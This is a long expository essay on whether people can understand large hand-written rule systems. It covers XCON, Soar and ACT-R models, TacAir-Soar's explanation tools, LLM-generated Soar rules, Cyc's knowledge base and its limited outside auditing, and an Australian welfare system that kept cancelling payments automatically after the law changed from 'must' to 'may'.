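Lines of code are no better than modules as a measure of how hard a program is to understand. Lehman objected that programmers with different habits write very different numbers of lines for the same function. Herraiz and colleagues answer that lines and modules give comparable results across thousands of systems, which is a fair defence of either as a measure of size, but not of understanding. The rewrite of R1 made it shorter and easier to follow, but deleting every comment from a program would make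 it shorter without making it easier to follow.

The weakness of branch counts is especially clear in rule bases. A rule either acts or doesn't, so it contains one decision and scores 2. All four cabinet rules score 2, and so would nearly every rule in XCON, however large the rule base became. The second cabinet resulted from rules changing facts that other rules used, which the score doesn't measure.

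Belady and Lehman's share of modules handled is a better measure because it at least depends on how far a change spreads. But Digital's rules for special customer guidelines would have scored very well on it, because the team edited almost none of the existing rules to add them, even though the new rules made the existing ones harder to predict.

### Ways to limit a change

Ordinary programmers can keep a change local in several ways. Belady and Lehman's list from the 1970s includes procedures with one entry and one exit, block structure (which restricts the parts of a program that can use a given variable), and passing values to a procedure explicitly instead of through global variables, which any part of the program can read or alter. Changes are harder to keep local in a flat rule base, meaning one undivided set of rules, because its working memory amounts to a large collection of global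 variables.

Procedures also have the advantage that an engineer must decide where to call them. In a conventional version of the cabinet program, an engineer adding a procedure to reserve a spare slot would probably wonder, when choosing where to call it, whether all the components had places yet. In OPS5, the engineer could add Rule 4 without considering this.

Types help less here. A type is a declared kind of data, and a compiler can use types to reject a program that treats a power supply as a disk before anybody runs it. Rule languages can have such checks too, and MYCIN's templates did a little of this checking. But Rule 4 would pass because it treats both the disk and the slot it refers to correctly.

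Rule bases and conventional programs differ more in how they can be tested. Lehman and Ramil recommend giving each programmer a small task with a precise specification, so that an E-type system is built from S-type parts that people can check separately. If a tester checked Rule 4 this way, with a placed disk and a free slot, it would correctly reserve the slot. The fault appears only when Rules 2 and 3 are present and the components enter memory in a particular order. Faults like this are why MYCIN's builders reran whole cases overnight. Conventional programs have such faults too, and Belady and Lehman thought that testing and inspection became steadily less effective at finding them as systems grew. But a tester who can rule out the individual parts has fewer places to look.

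An interface is an agreement about what one part of a program may assume about another. As long as both sides keep to it, someone can rewrite one part without reading the other. Belady and Lehman doubted that people would keep to it. A hardware component has a limited number of pins, but nothing physical limits the connections between two parts of a program. A programmer can break an interface by referring to something inside another part, perhaps after a private word with its author. Belady and Lehman expected this to happen most during urgent repairs, and proposed sending all communication between parts through hardware channels that nobody could bypass. The rule files in the Hubble system and the modules in XCON had even weaker boundaries, because a rule could cross them without breaking any agreement.

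These devices work only if somebody maintains them. OS/360 was divided into modules from the start, and by its twentieth release programmers were handling more than half of them each time. Half of XCON's rules changed in a year, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it depends on how many products Digital changed as well as on how many rules each change touched. A fair comparison would require knowing how many rules maintainers had to read, and how many they then had to edit, for a single new product.

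## Rule interactions in Soar and ACT-R models

In the toy cabinet program, the engine chose between placing the power supply and reserving its slot by checking which facts were newest, a test unrelated to cabinet design. Soar and ACT-R make such choices in other ways. Both are cognitive architectures, which are fixed program structures meant to model the human mind. Researchers use them to write models of particular tasks, largely as rules. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) calls them the two oldest and most widely used. People have mostly used Soar to build AI agents, while ACT-R's users concentrate on modelling human behaviour and relating it to the brain.

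### One decision in Soar

In OPS5, each matching rule is a candidate action and the engine picks one. In Soar, the candidates are operators, which are steps such as unstacking a block or moving a robot forward. Some rules propose operators, others evaluate the proposals, and others carry out the selected operator. Rules that match at the same stage act in parallel, so Soar needs no policy for choosing among them. An evaluation rule adds a preference, such as "A is better than B" or "reject C". Once no more rules can act, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator.

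This makes explicit some of the roles that XCON's maintainers had to infer. Suppose an engineer rewrites the cabinet program for Soar. The rules have the same conditions as before, but now they only propose placing a component, reserving a spare slot or adding a cabinet, and three more rules carry out these operators. Suppose the program also contains general rules for comparing operators by trying them out. Under OPS5, the trouble began when the disk was in slot B, slot A was free and the power supply was unplaced. From there, Soar continues like this:

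1. The rules for placing and for reserving both match, and both act. Working memory now contains two proposed operators, "put the power supply in slot A" and "reserve slot A".
2. No rule ranks the two operators, so no further rule acts.
3. The decision procedure has no basis for a choice. Soar calls this deadlock an impasse and opens a substate, a separate part of working memory for solving the problem of which operator to choose.
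4. In the substate, the general rules try each operator on a copy of the situation. Placing the power supply finishes the order with one cabinet, whereas reserving the slot leads to a second cabinet.
5. The general rules conclude that placing is better. This preference passes to the main problem, the decision procedure selects the placing operator, and Soar removes the substate.
6. The power supply goes into slot A. The slot is no longer free, so Soar withdraws the proposal to reserve it.

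The customer pays for one cabinet, whatever order the clerk typed the components in, because Soar's decision procedure ignores the age of facts. This is an improvement on OPS5, which silently settled the gaps in the engineer's knowledge that Soar turned into problems to solve.

Someone who has only the rules would still have trouble following steps 2 and 4. The impasse at step 2 happens because no rule ranks the two operators, and nothing in the program's text marks that gap. The gap is obvious in a program this small, but in a large one the reader would have to check every rule that might add a preference about either operator. At step 4, the outcome depends on a simulated run governed by general rules that do not mention slots or cabinets.

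Step 6 is also difficult because a fact in Soar can disappear without any rule deleting it. In OPS5, a reader can search for the rule that removed a fact. Soar's proposals and other conclusions last only while the conditions that produced them hold. In Laird's example, a robot has a rule that proposes moving forward when nothing blocks its path, and the proposal vanishes if an obstacle comes within range. Changes that an operator makes do persist, so a reader needs to know what kind of rule created a fact to know how long it will last.

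The engineer could avoid the impasse by adding an evaluation rule, "placing a component is better than reserving a slot". A reader can then see the preference in the rule's text, which is close to the explicit control Georgeff wanted. But preferences from different rules combine, so if somebody later adds a rule that reserving is better for customers who have paid for expansion, those customers' orders will produce contradictory preferences and another impasse.

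A log of impasses can also be ambiguous. Laird distinguishes cases where no rule proposes an operator, where preferences are insufficient or conflicting, and where the same operator stays selected over several cycles. The last case usually means that the program lacks the knowledge to carry out the operator, but it can also mean that a robot is still moving and the program only has to wait.

### Rules that the program adds

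After step 5, Soar can also learn by a mechanism its developers call chunking. *Causal Models and Learning for Robust Human Behavior Models* (Nielsen, Beard and Lisse, 2003) describes how it works. When work in a substate produces a result, Soar creates a new rule whose action is that result and whose conditions are the facts that helped to produce it. In the cabinet example, the new rule would be roughly "if a model-X disk has no reserved slot, a power supply is unplaced and the two compete for the last free slot, placing the power supply is better". The next time this situation arises, the rule acts at step 1 and there is no impasse.

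Nobody wrote this rule, and it omits the reason for it, which is the price of a second cabinet. Clancey's physicians similarly left out the steps that explained the ban on tetracycline, and chunking makes this kind of omission automatically. Developers can still print and read the learned rules, since they are ordinary Soar rules. But two copies of a program that started with the same rules may contain different ones after processing different orders for a week, and the original file no longer describes either copy.

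Nielsen and colleagues tried to use chunking in TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft. They wanted a simulated pilot that had recovered from a failure, such as flying too slowly, to remember which action had worked. They ran into three problems:

- Soar learned the effect of any action that reached outside the substate, such as a command to the aircraft, as soon as the program tried it. It was therefore very hard not to learn actions that then failed.
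- The program could judge success only by checking the aircraft's instruments, so those readings became conditions of the new rule. A rule learned from correcting a low speed would then match only when the speed was already right.
- Chunking dealt badly with time, for example with learning to do something and wait ten seconds to see if it worked.

The developers ended up having the program count successes and failures for each action, with learning switched on only briefly. They thought this seemed to subvert the purpose of chunking, and they left open whether the fault was in the mechanism or in how they had used it. Their account covers only one application in 2003, but it shows that experienced developers who understood the definition of chunking well were still surprised by the rules it produced.

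### Choosing by utility in ACT-R

ACT-R lets only one rule act at a time. Its rules match against a few small stores called buffers. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of both architectures, lists goal, retrieval, perceptual and motor buffers. Soar's working memory has no size limit, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). ACT-R's small buffers therefore ease one of Davis and King's worries, that a reader must keep the entire contents of memory in mind.

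It is harder to predict which rule ACT-R will apply when several match. ACT-R gives every rule a utility, a number that reflects how well the rule has worked, and adds random noise to it on each cycle. It then applies the matching rule with the highest total. If two rules match, with utilities U₁ and U₂, the probability that ACT-R applies the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(U₁ − U₂)/(√2·s))), where s sets the amount of noise. After a reward R, a rule's utility changes from U to U + α(R − U), where α is the learning rate.

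Suppose a model of a child adding 4 and 2 has one rule for trying to remember the answer, with a utility of 5, and another for counting, with a utility of 4. If the noise parameter s is 0.5, the model tries to remember about 80% of the time. If it tries once and fails, with a reward of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, the utility of remembering drops to 4 and the two rules become equally likely, although the text of both is unchanged. Even when the remembering rule is chosen, the model may not find the answer, because each fact's activation level affects whether and how quickly the model can recall it.

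Modellers want much of this variation, since people also answer the same question differently from one day to the next. But it means that even someone who knows the rules, the utilities and the noise can't reliably predict a single run. They can predict how often the model will do something over many runs, which isn't possible from the rules alone.

### Judging TacAir-Soar from outside

TacAir-Soar is a much larger program of this kind. *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition* (Jones and Laird, 1997) reports that it had over 4,500 rules for more than 400 operators in 1997. Nielsen and colleagues put it at about 8,000 rules in 2003. *Automated intelligent pilots for combat flight simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour military exercise in 1997.

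Military experts judged TacAir-Soar by observing its manoeuvres, its use of weapons and its radio messages, and they accepted its behaviour as correct if it fitted a plausible plan that a human expert would carry out. Jones and Laird state that the experts could not see the program's step-by-step reasoning. Unlike MYCIN's physicians, who had examined rules one at a time, these experts never tested whether the program's rules were legible. Their approval is good evidence that the program flew sensibly in the situations they saw. Jones and Laird acknowledge that sensible flying doesn't by itself show that the program reasons as a pilot does, though they argue that realistic instruments, controls and time limits forced the design in that direction.

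The developers could read the rules and print what happened in a run. However, Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, who worked at the company that developed TacAir-Soar, report in *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006) that the knowledge engineers knew the rules but had typically never done the job the agent was simulating, and that the subject experts typically had no programming expertise. The people who could read a rule were therefore poorly placed to judge whether it was right.

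Access to the rules did not make the developers confident either. Nielsen and colleagues list re-engineering after failures among the largest development costs of such models. They expected failures in any nontrivial system, so they worked on having the program detect its own failures and recover. They attributed the failures to missing knowledge, not to how Soar represents it.

### Tools for asking why

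Soar programmers have good tools for reconstructing a run. In his practitioner's guide, *Debugging guidance*, Marinier explains how to print a trace, stop the program before a particular rule acts, and write rules that halt the run if an assumption fails. He considers the preferences command invaluable. It lists the proposed operators and their preferences and can name the rules that created any fact, much like HOW in MYCIN. In his Towers of Hanoi example, it shows that a single rule produced all three values of one attribute.

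The guide is also evidence that these tools are hard to learn. Marinier gets questions "all the time" about how to find things out in Soar, which has around a hundred commands, and he says that nobody has really documented how to get the most from the debuggers. Changes made for speed can also make rules harder to understand. A rule whose conditions match large sets of facts can slow the program or even exhaust the computer's memory, and Marinier's remedies include rewriting the rule or moving a computationally demanding condition into its own rule. A reader who doesn't know that rules were separated for speed may look for a reason in the subject being modeled.

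People who use an agent without programming it need different help. Frank Ritter, Steven Haynes and their colleagues studied the questions that experts and novices asked about a TacAir-Soar agent while using a display of its goals and perceptions. Taylor and colleagues built on that work and sorted the questions into types. In their examples, answering "How many missiles do you have?" takes only the current facts, while answering "Why did you fire your missile?" takes a record of the run. "Why didn't you fire your missile?" is harder to answer because it is about something that did not happen, and the purpose of a goal may be known only to the designer. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a record of the run was clearly not enough, so they added descriptions of air combat and of the agent's design.

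Taylor and colleagues also had to decide whether the agent should explain itself. In Debrief, a 1994 system, it did, and it could simulate hypothetical situations to answer questions. The agent had direct access to its own reasoning, but according to Taylor and colleagues this tied the explanations closely to one agent and slowed that agent down. They used a separate program that watches the agent and reconstructs its reasons from the added descriptions. This program can work with many kinds of agent, but they recognised that it has no direct access to the agent's reasoning. If a developer changed a rule for intercepting aircraft and forgot to update the design description, the explanation could be wrong even though it read well.

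Taylor and colleagues tested the explanations on six software testers and six knowledge engineers. All twelve studied a description of a correct intercept and then watched recordings of an agent that flew correctly, chose the wrong missile, or began the intercept too early. Half of each group used the display with explanations, and the other half used a reduced display that showed little more than flight data and weapons.

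Most participants noticed mistakes that were visible in what the aircraft did. When the agent did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reasons, the mistake was hard or impossible to see. People with explanations described the agent's reasoning better, and most of them detected errors much more consistently. The study measured this with only three people in each combination of job and display, and its scores were not published. The display with explanations also showed the enemy's range, which may be why its users were more accurate about distances. The result is still a problem for the earlier method of watching TacAir-Soar, because an expert who approved a manoeuvre could not tell whether the program had reached it by sound reasoning.

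### Higher-level languages

Other researchers tried to change what modellers have to write. In *An abstract language for cognitive modeling*, Jones, Crossman and colleagues (2006) argue that the languages of most architectures are very low-level, which hinders modellers. Their alternative, HLSR, lets a modeller describe a model once, in terms that apply to several architectures. The drawback for psychologists is that if HLSR decides how to turn a description into ACT-R rules, it also settles details that may be part of the theory the model is supposed to test.

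Herbal, from Ritter and Haynes's group at Penn State, is a graphical editor in which a modeller defines states and operators. A compiler then writes the Soar rules. The modeller can also record the reason for each part, and Herbal uses these reasons to answer questions about the model. XPLAIN had similar aims but generated the program from the reasons, whereas a modeller using Herbal can apparently change an operator and leave the old reason attached. *Designs for explaining intelligent agents*, a later paper on Herbal, turns findings about users' questions into designs that other developers can reuse.

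The evidence for Herbal is partly anecdotal. In *An architectural overlay*, a 2006 report to the US Office of Naval Research, Ritter and Haynes say that students using Herbal found Soar easier than previous classes had, but add that they did no formal study. They have timings for one undergraduate, who needed about three minutes per rule by the end of building a model of about 30 rules. This was as fast as graduate students using an earlier language, TAQL, who worked about three times as fast as people writing plain Soar.

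The report makes larger claims for G2A, which translates descriptions of a task into ACT-R. In one place, a model that took a student 60 hours to build in ACT-R took 30 minutes in G2A. A few pages later, the figures for what seems to be the same comparison are 40 hours and two hours. The saving is large either way, but the estimate comes from comparing two people.

These figures measure how quickly people write models, not how well someone can read, debug or reuse a model that another person wrote. Ritter and Haynes had used Herbal only for models of 10 to 100 rules, and they called its use on larger ones an "open, empirical question". They expected 400 operators to be far easier to manage than 1,200 unstructured rules, a ratio of three rules per operator. TacAir-Soar had about eleven per operator in 1997. If operators in large systems need that many rules, a language like Herbal could hide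 more detail than Ritter and Haynes assumed, but a developer might also have to understand more compiled rules when something goes wrong.

### Soar rules from language models

In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used Gemini and Qwen large language models to write Soar rules for 100 water-jug puzzles, such as measuring one litre with a three-litre and a five-litre jug. Without an example, the models produced no working programs. With one example, they succeeded on 55% and 66% of the puzzles. In the full method, one model writes rules, Soar runs them, and another model uses the trace to suggest corrections. This raised success to 86% for Gemini and 91% for Qwen.

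The researchers also wrote a simple set of rules by hand, which solved 84% of the puzzles but took about 27,000 decisions on average, compared with about 15 for the generated rules and eight for the shortest solutions. The hand-written rules were presumably easy to read, since each describes something like filling or emptying a jug. But someone who had read them all would have had little idea of the route the program would take, because that depends mostly on how the rules rank the possible moves. Yuan and colleagues measured whether rules worked and how many decisions they took. They left readability to a second language model, which judged it as one of its criteria for correcting the rules.

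*CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system built on Soar. When Soar reaches an impasse, where a reader of its rules is most likely to have trouble following them, the system passes the problem to a language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. CogRec's developers present it as a way to make recommendations explainable, and a developer can trace a recommendation to the rules that produced it. A developer who doubted the learned preference in the cabinet example could rerun the comparison and see the second cabinet appear, but the steps behind a learned rule in CogRec took place inside the language model. The developer can read the rule's conditions and conclusion but not those steps, so a rule made from a mistaken answer looks just like a sound one.

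## Cyc and the understanding of millions of assertions

The builders of Cyc wrote its contents by hand and checked each statement before adding it, whereas CogRec gets new rules from a language model while it runs. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the common sense that writers expect of their readers. Lenat (1995) gives the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the police, or the demonstrators if "advocated" replaces "feared". The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program needs to know something about police and demonstrators to get both right.

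According to Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, the original plan was to spend ten years encoding 400 sample articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. Lenat and Marcus (2023) write in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc began much like an expert system, with structured descriptions of concepts and an engine that ran if-then rules. By the late 1980s, the team had moved to CycL, a logical language meant to express almost anything people say to each other. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" look alike in English, but Swedes share a king and not a mother. In logic, the first becomes "there is a king x such that, for each Swede y, x is y's king", and the second becomes "for each Swede y, there is a mother x such that x is y's mother".

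Entries in CycL are called assertions. Many have an if-then form, but like AT&T's product descriptions, they state what is true, so using one doesn't delete a fact that another needs. However, almost all assertions are true only by default, so one about a special case can override a general one.

### What the counts include

Published figures for Cyc's size cover different versions and different kinds of entry.

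| Date | Size | What the count includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 100,000 concepts and 1 million axioms | Axioms entered by hand. Cyc had also inferred and stored millions more. | Lenat |
| 2012 | 239,000 concepts and about 2 million facts | OpenCyc 4.0, the free public version. Most of the facts only classify things. | Davis |
| 2016 | 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts | ResearchCyc, which researchers could license | Davis |
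| 2023 | tens of millions of assertions | Assertions written by hand for the full system, nearly all of them general rules of thumb | Lenat and Marcus |

*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts Cyc's total at about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce. A person reading one assertion every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 42 years to read them all. Reading XCON's 6,200 rules at the same speed would take about two days.

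The number of assertions is also a poor measure of how much knowledge Cyc contains, because one general assertion can replace many specific ones. Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc would have needed around a hundred million assertions like "no moose is a mouse" to cover the 10,000 most common types of living things. The team instead linked Cyc to the biological classification of species and added one rule, by which Cyc assumes that two categories have no members in common unless one is a kind of the other.

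### Contexts that need not agree

Cyc's assertions could not all be true together. There are Jedi in *Star Wars* but none in the real world, and the king of Sweden changes over time. The team therefore placed assertions in contexts, also called microtheories. Each context has assumptions that apply to everything in it, so an assertion in the 2023 context does not have to begin "In the year 2023". A specialised context inherits from more general ones. The context for Canadian professional hockey, for example, inherits from those for Canadian sports, professional sports, hockey, the period after 1900 and the real world. By 2023 about 10,000 contexts had names, and Cyc could create others as needed, for example by combining two.

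The builders require consistency only within a context, and only between assertions that they have marked as true without exception. Defaults may conflict. If the *Star Wars* context contains "Luke is a Jedi" and the real-world context contains "there are no Jedi", both assertions can stand because neither context inherits from the other. The contradiction would appear only if someone created a context that inherited from both, perhaps for a museum exhibition about the films. To make the whole knowledge base consistent, the team would have to rule out conflicts among about 450 trillion pairs of assertions, including some intentional conflicts.

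Contexts make assertions shorter, but a reader then has to find an assertion's context, and whatever that context inherits from, to know when the assertion applies. MYCIN's rules on meningitis, by contrast, include their own context. Reasoning across contexts is harder still to follow. If P is true in one context and "P implies Q" is true in another, Cyc needs further rules, about contexts themselves, to decide where Q holds, and those rules appear in neither original assertion.

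### Two forms of the same assertion

Nobody has found a general method for drawing conclusions quickly from assertions in a language as expressive as CycL. Cyc therefore stores the same knowledge in more than one form. Assertions at what Lenat called the epistemological level are in CycL, which people can read and edit, while the heuristic level uses formats that suit fast, specialised reasoning modules.

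For example, to work out from the CycL assertions whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a program might have to follow dozens of links from one place to a larger one. Cyc's module for such relations works out these chains in advance and can then find the answer in one step. Other modules solve sets of linear equations, apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 modules by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. At each step, the most efficient module that can make progress runs, and the others are then tried on what remains of the problem. This resembles a rule engine's cycle, with modules in place of rules and speed as the policy for conflict resolution.

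Cyc's last resort was a general theorem prover that worked directly on the logic. Lenat and Marcus disclose in a footnote that, over decades, more than a million consecutive queries that reached it had timed out. Around 2013 the team turned it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Even so, the prover had connected the answers most directly to the readable text. Without it, Cyc may fail to reach a conclusion that follows from its assertions because no module covers the necessary steps. Someone who has read only the CycL can't tell which conclusions it will miss.

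### Reading an assertion and a proof

Single assertions are fairly easy to read. Lenat and Marcus write "people love their children" as

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, whenever x is a person and y is x's child, x loves y. The reader has to know the order of the terms in each relation. In parent(x, y), the first term is the parent, but in daughter(p, d), from the same worked example, the second term is the daughter. Someone who assumed that both relations used the same order would read one of them backwards.

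The Cyc team had a similar experience when it asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. Although the team members were expert readers looking at a single sentence, the result amazed them at first because it looked nearly right. On closer reading, they found that it represented the date as the thing that touched the object, gave several relations the wrong name or the wrong number of terms, and included nothing to represent "you".

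Their main example of a proof starts with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. The question is whether the person is smiling. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Slightly simplified, the argument runs as follows:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves this daughter.
2. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that the daughter has taken her first step.
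3. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, so the person is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption.

Cyc can show its chain of reasoning in somewhat stilted English, with the origin of every fact and rule it used. A person who keeps asking why should eventually reach basic assumptions about love and happiness, while MYCIN's answers went no further than its rules.

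The conclusion could still be false, because each of the argument's six general assumptions has exceptions. If each assumption holds 95% of the time and the exceptions are independent, all six hold together about 74% of the time. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step is 99% reliable, the same calculation gives only about a 37% chance that they all hold. A reader could check and agree with every step of such an argument and still be wrong to trust its conclusion. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually-true steps can lead to error, and they suggest comparing the results with what people write.

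### Predicting an answer

To predict an answer, a reader needs to know which arguments Cyc will find and which it will prefer. Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer, then uses rules about arguments to choose among them, usually favouring the more specific. In one example, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but the example uses the invented premise that most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc prefers the conclusion that Fred speaks Basque. In reality, most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. An advantage of having a trace is that a reader who knew the city would find this mistake immediately.

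Before Cyc runs, there is no trace to read, so the reader would have to find every assertion that bears on Fred, in every context that applies, among tens of millions. Lenat and Marcus say that a single round of reasoning from everything in Cyc could produce tens of billions of new conclusions. The outcome also depends on time, because Cyc gives its modules a time budget that varies with the application, interrupts those that overrun, and does not call those whose own time estimates are too long. If the argument about Vitoria took too long to find, Cyc could conclude that Fred speaks Spanish, and the trace of that answer would look sensible.

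Davis thinks it is probably harder to keep Cyc from being distracted by the wrong rules than to give it enough rules. He asked the Cyc team to publish examples with variants, so that others could see why the program did not go astray. He called the number of published examples "astonishingly small" and said that most involved only simple classification.

### Finding the right place for a change

Someone who adds an assertion to Cyc first has to choose its context. *Usability of upper level ontologies*, a 2010 study of ResearchCyc by Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran, found that every context was a direct subtype of the most general one, BaseKB, even if it was also an indirect subtype through several others. The context for clothing, for example, came under the one for manufactured objects and also directly under BaseKB. People therefore had to work out the real hierarchy by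 hand, and it was 50 levels deep in places. Choosing the right context could take a trained ontologist (Cyc's equivalent of a knowledge engineer) several minutes. At five minutes each, choosing contexts for a hundred assertions would take a full working day, not counting the time needed to check whether the assertions were true.

Davis wondered whether the 50 levels were a feature, an unavoidable result of Cyc's design, or carelessness that somebody should clean up, but outsiders could not tell which.

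The ontologist also has to decide how general to make the assertion. Lenat and Marcus describe a tool that helps people move from "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts", which they call a good default. As worded in English, the general version fails for any object whose parts have parts. A hoof, for example, is part of both a horse and its leg, which are different physical objects. An ontologist could exclude cases where one object is part of the other, but would then have to consider two houses that share a wall.

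Another tool warns the ontologist when existing knowledge appears to contradict a new assertion. The usual remedy is to separate the contexts in which each assertion holds. The tool is more help than XCON's maintainers seem to have had, and it might catch the problem with the hoof, but it can't find errors caused by missing assertions. Early in the project, Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after being melted into slag. Its builders had entered that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but not that a statue depends on its shape. The rule about living things has the same weakness. If someone adds wolves and forgets to record that they are mammals, Cyc can conclude that no wolf is a mammal, even though every assertion entered is correct.

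MYCIN's builders reran old cases after each set of changes. Davis asked how Cyc's team checked that a new fact had not broken something that used to work, and found nothing published on it.

### How much outsiders could check

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project in 1994 and wrote a critical report. People were still arguing about it on a mailing list in 2001, where one contributor wrote that if Pratt wanted more objective measures, he should create them. Another replied, in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, that the report had been "a pretty big black eye" for the project. The second contributor thought that Cyc, with half a million rules in 1994, clearly could not yet apply common sense usefully, and that Pratt was politely telling Lenat to stop making claims he could not support objectively. The exchange is second-hand opinion and gives little evidence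 of which questions Cyc got wrong.

Davis was still asking for such measures in 2016. He presumes that nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true, because people wrote them by hand. His main worry about accuracy is that they may have used symbols inconsistently, so that one assertion is true under one meaning of a symbol and another only under a slightly different meaning. Something similar happened to the word "significance" in MYCIN's rules. Davis thinks only a very careful analysis would find such cases. Neither he nor Lenat and Marcus give an error rate or a count of duplicates.

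If outsiders had access, they could do an inexpensive first audit by checking 300 assertions drawn at random. Even if all 300 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, which would mean 300,000 false assertions in a knowledge base of 30 million.

Access was the main difficulty. Davis reports that newcomers found Cyc hard to use and its internals even harder to inspect, so any evaluation would need the team's cooperation. The last extensive description of the system was a 1990 book by Lenat and R. V. Guha, which Davis found hard to read and more concerned with architecture than with content. Few outside researchers used Cyc, even in Davis's field, knowledge representation. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it. He thinks it showed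 that logic alone is not enough to describe the world.

Cycorp, the company Lenat set up to continue the project, had customers, and Davis reasons that they must have been fairly satisfied, since somebody had been paying the bills for 30 years. In March 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Lenat considered Cyc ready for commercial use. Cycorp withdrew much of its public documentation around then. It discontinued OpenCyc in 2017, and ResearchCyc was also unavailable by about 2019, so outsiders lost access to even the partial versions of Cyc.

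Lenat and Marcus argue that an AI's reasoning should be auditable, meaning that it can justify each answer down to its basic assumptions and the source of each one. They think this matters most in fields such as medicine. Their best evidence is a project with the Cleveland Clinic, where statistical analysis of patients' genomes had produced many unreliable links between mutations and diseases. Cyc looked for a chain of causes behind each link, for example from a mutation through a gene, a protein and several further steps to early osteoporosis. Such a chain often predicted something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could look for in the patients' records. Checking these predictions is a better test than asking whether each step sounds reasonable, because the data can contradict the explanation. But Lenat and Marcus do not say how many of the predictions were right.

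Their case is also an insider's account. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat 1950–2023*, describes himself as a junior partner who helped polish what both men knew would probably be Lenat's last paper. Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a month after it appeared. Little independent information about Cyc has come out since. Liu's account, the fullest, draws on archives and concludes that the project failed because the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted, a system that would learn for itself by reading and experimenting, never came. Liu is judging Cyc's progress towards general intelligence, and Cyc could have missed that goal and still produced good explanations. To find out whether it did, someone outside Cycorp would need to question the full system and follow the traces back to the assertions behind them.

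## Coded eligibility rules in public benefit systems

Governments also depend on large sets of hand-written rules that outsiders cannot inspect. US states, for example, use what the Digital Government Hub calls integrated eligibility systems, which take applications for several benefits and apply coded rules to decide who qualifies. These systems don't necessarily use a rule engine like OPS5, but here too it is unclear whether anyone understands all the rules together. In one respect they should be easier to check than XCON or Cyc, because their rules come from published law, and anyone who could read both the law and the code could compare the two.

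In practice, hardly anyone can understand the eligibility rules coded into public benefit systems. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a law review article, reports that programmers have put wrong rules into these systems, usually by mistake or inattention, and that the systems then cut or ended people's benefits without explanation.

### A change from "must" to "may"

A benefit rule goes through several texts before it affects anyone. A legislature passes a statute, officials write regulations under it, and other officials write a policy manual for staff. Analysts then restate the manual as business rules, which describe what the software should do, and programmers turn those into code. At any step, people can make a mistake or fail to pass on a change.

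The Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia introduced in 2018, has a similar set of layers, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025). It penalises unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks such as job searches and appointments. They get demerit points for missed tasks, and those with enough points enter the "Penalty Zone". There, a person loses one week's payment for the first missed task and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, the person loses the payment entirely and must wait four weeks and apply again.

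In April 2022, Parliament changed one word in the rule about these penalties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examines how far the change was put into practice.

| Layer | Before April 2022 | After April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | If someone persistently fails without a reasonable excuse, the official must reduce or cancel the payment | The official may reduce or cancel it |
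| Legal instrument under the statute | Governs how officials decide on failures and penalties | Amended |
| Policy guide | Describes the penalty process | Unchanged |
| Staff procedure | Decide whether the excuse is reasonable and, if not, record the failure | Unchanged |
| Code | Cancel the payment as soon as someone records a third failure | Unchanged |

Suppose a man in the Penalty Zone oversleeps, misses a morning appointment and turns up that afternoon. It is his third failure, and the official decides that oversleeping is not a reasonable excuse. Before April 2022, the official had to penalise him. After that, the official also had to consider whether cancelling his payment was appropriate, and the government's explanation of the bill gave late attendance as an example of when cancellation might not be. But the official still recorded the failure the same way, and the program cancelled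 the payment at once.

In total, 964 people lost their payments this way before the government paused such cancellations in July 2024. The payment is ordinarily worth between $715 and $837 a fortnight, and the Ombudsman cites an estimate that a single adult needs $978 a fortnight to stay out of poverty.

The texts were readable, and the policy guide gave a fair description of what the program did, but the people who knew the law and the people who knew the program each relied on the other. Policy staff in the employment department thought its lawyers knew that cancellation was automatic. The lawyers thought the policy staff understood that the new wording would not support automation. In April 2021, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". Four days later, the department repeated that it intended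 no change in practice, and Services Australia seems to have accepted this. Other government departments had a chance to comment on the bill, but they could not see the program.

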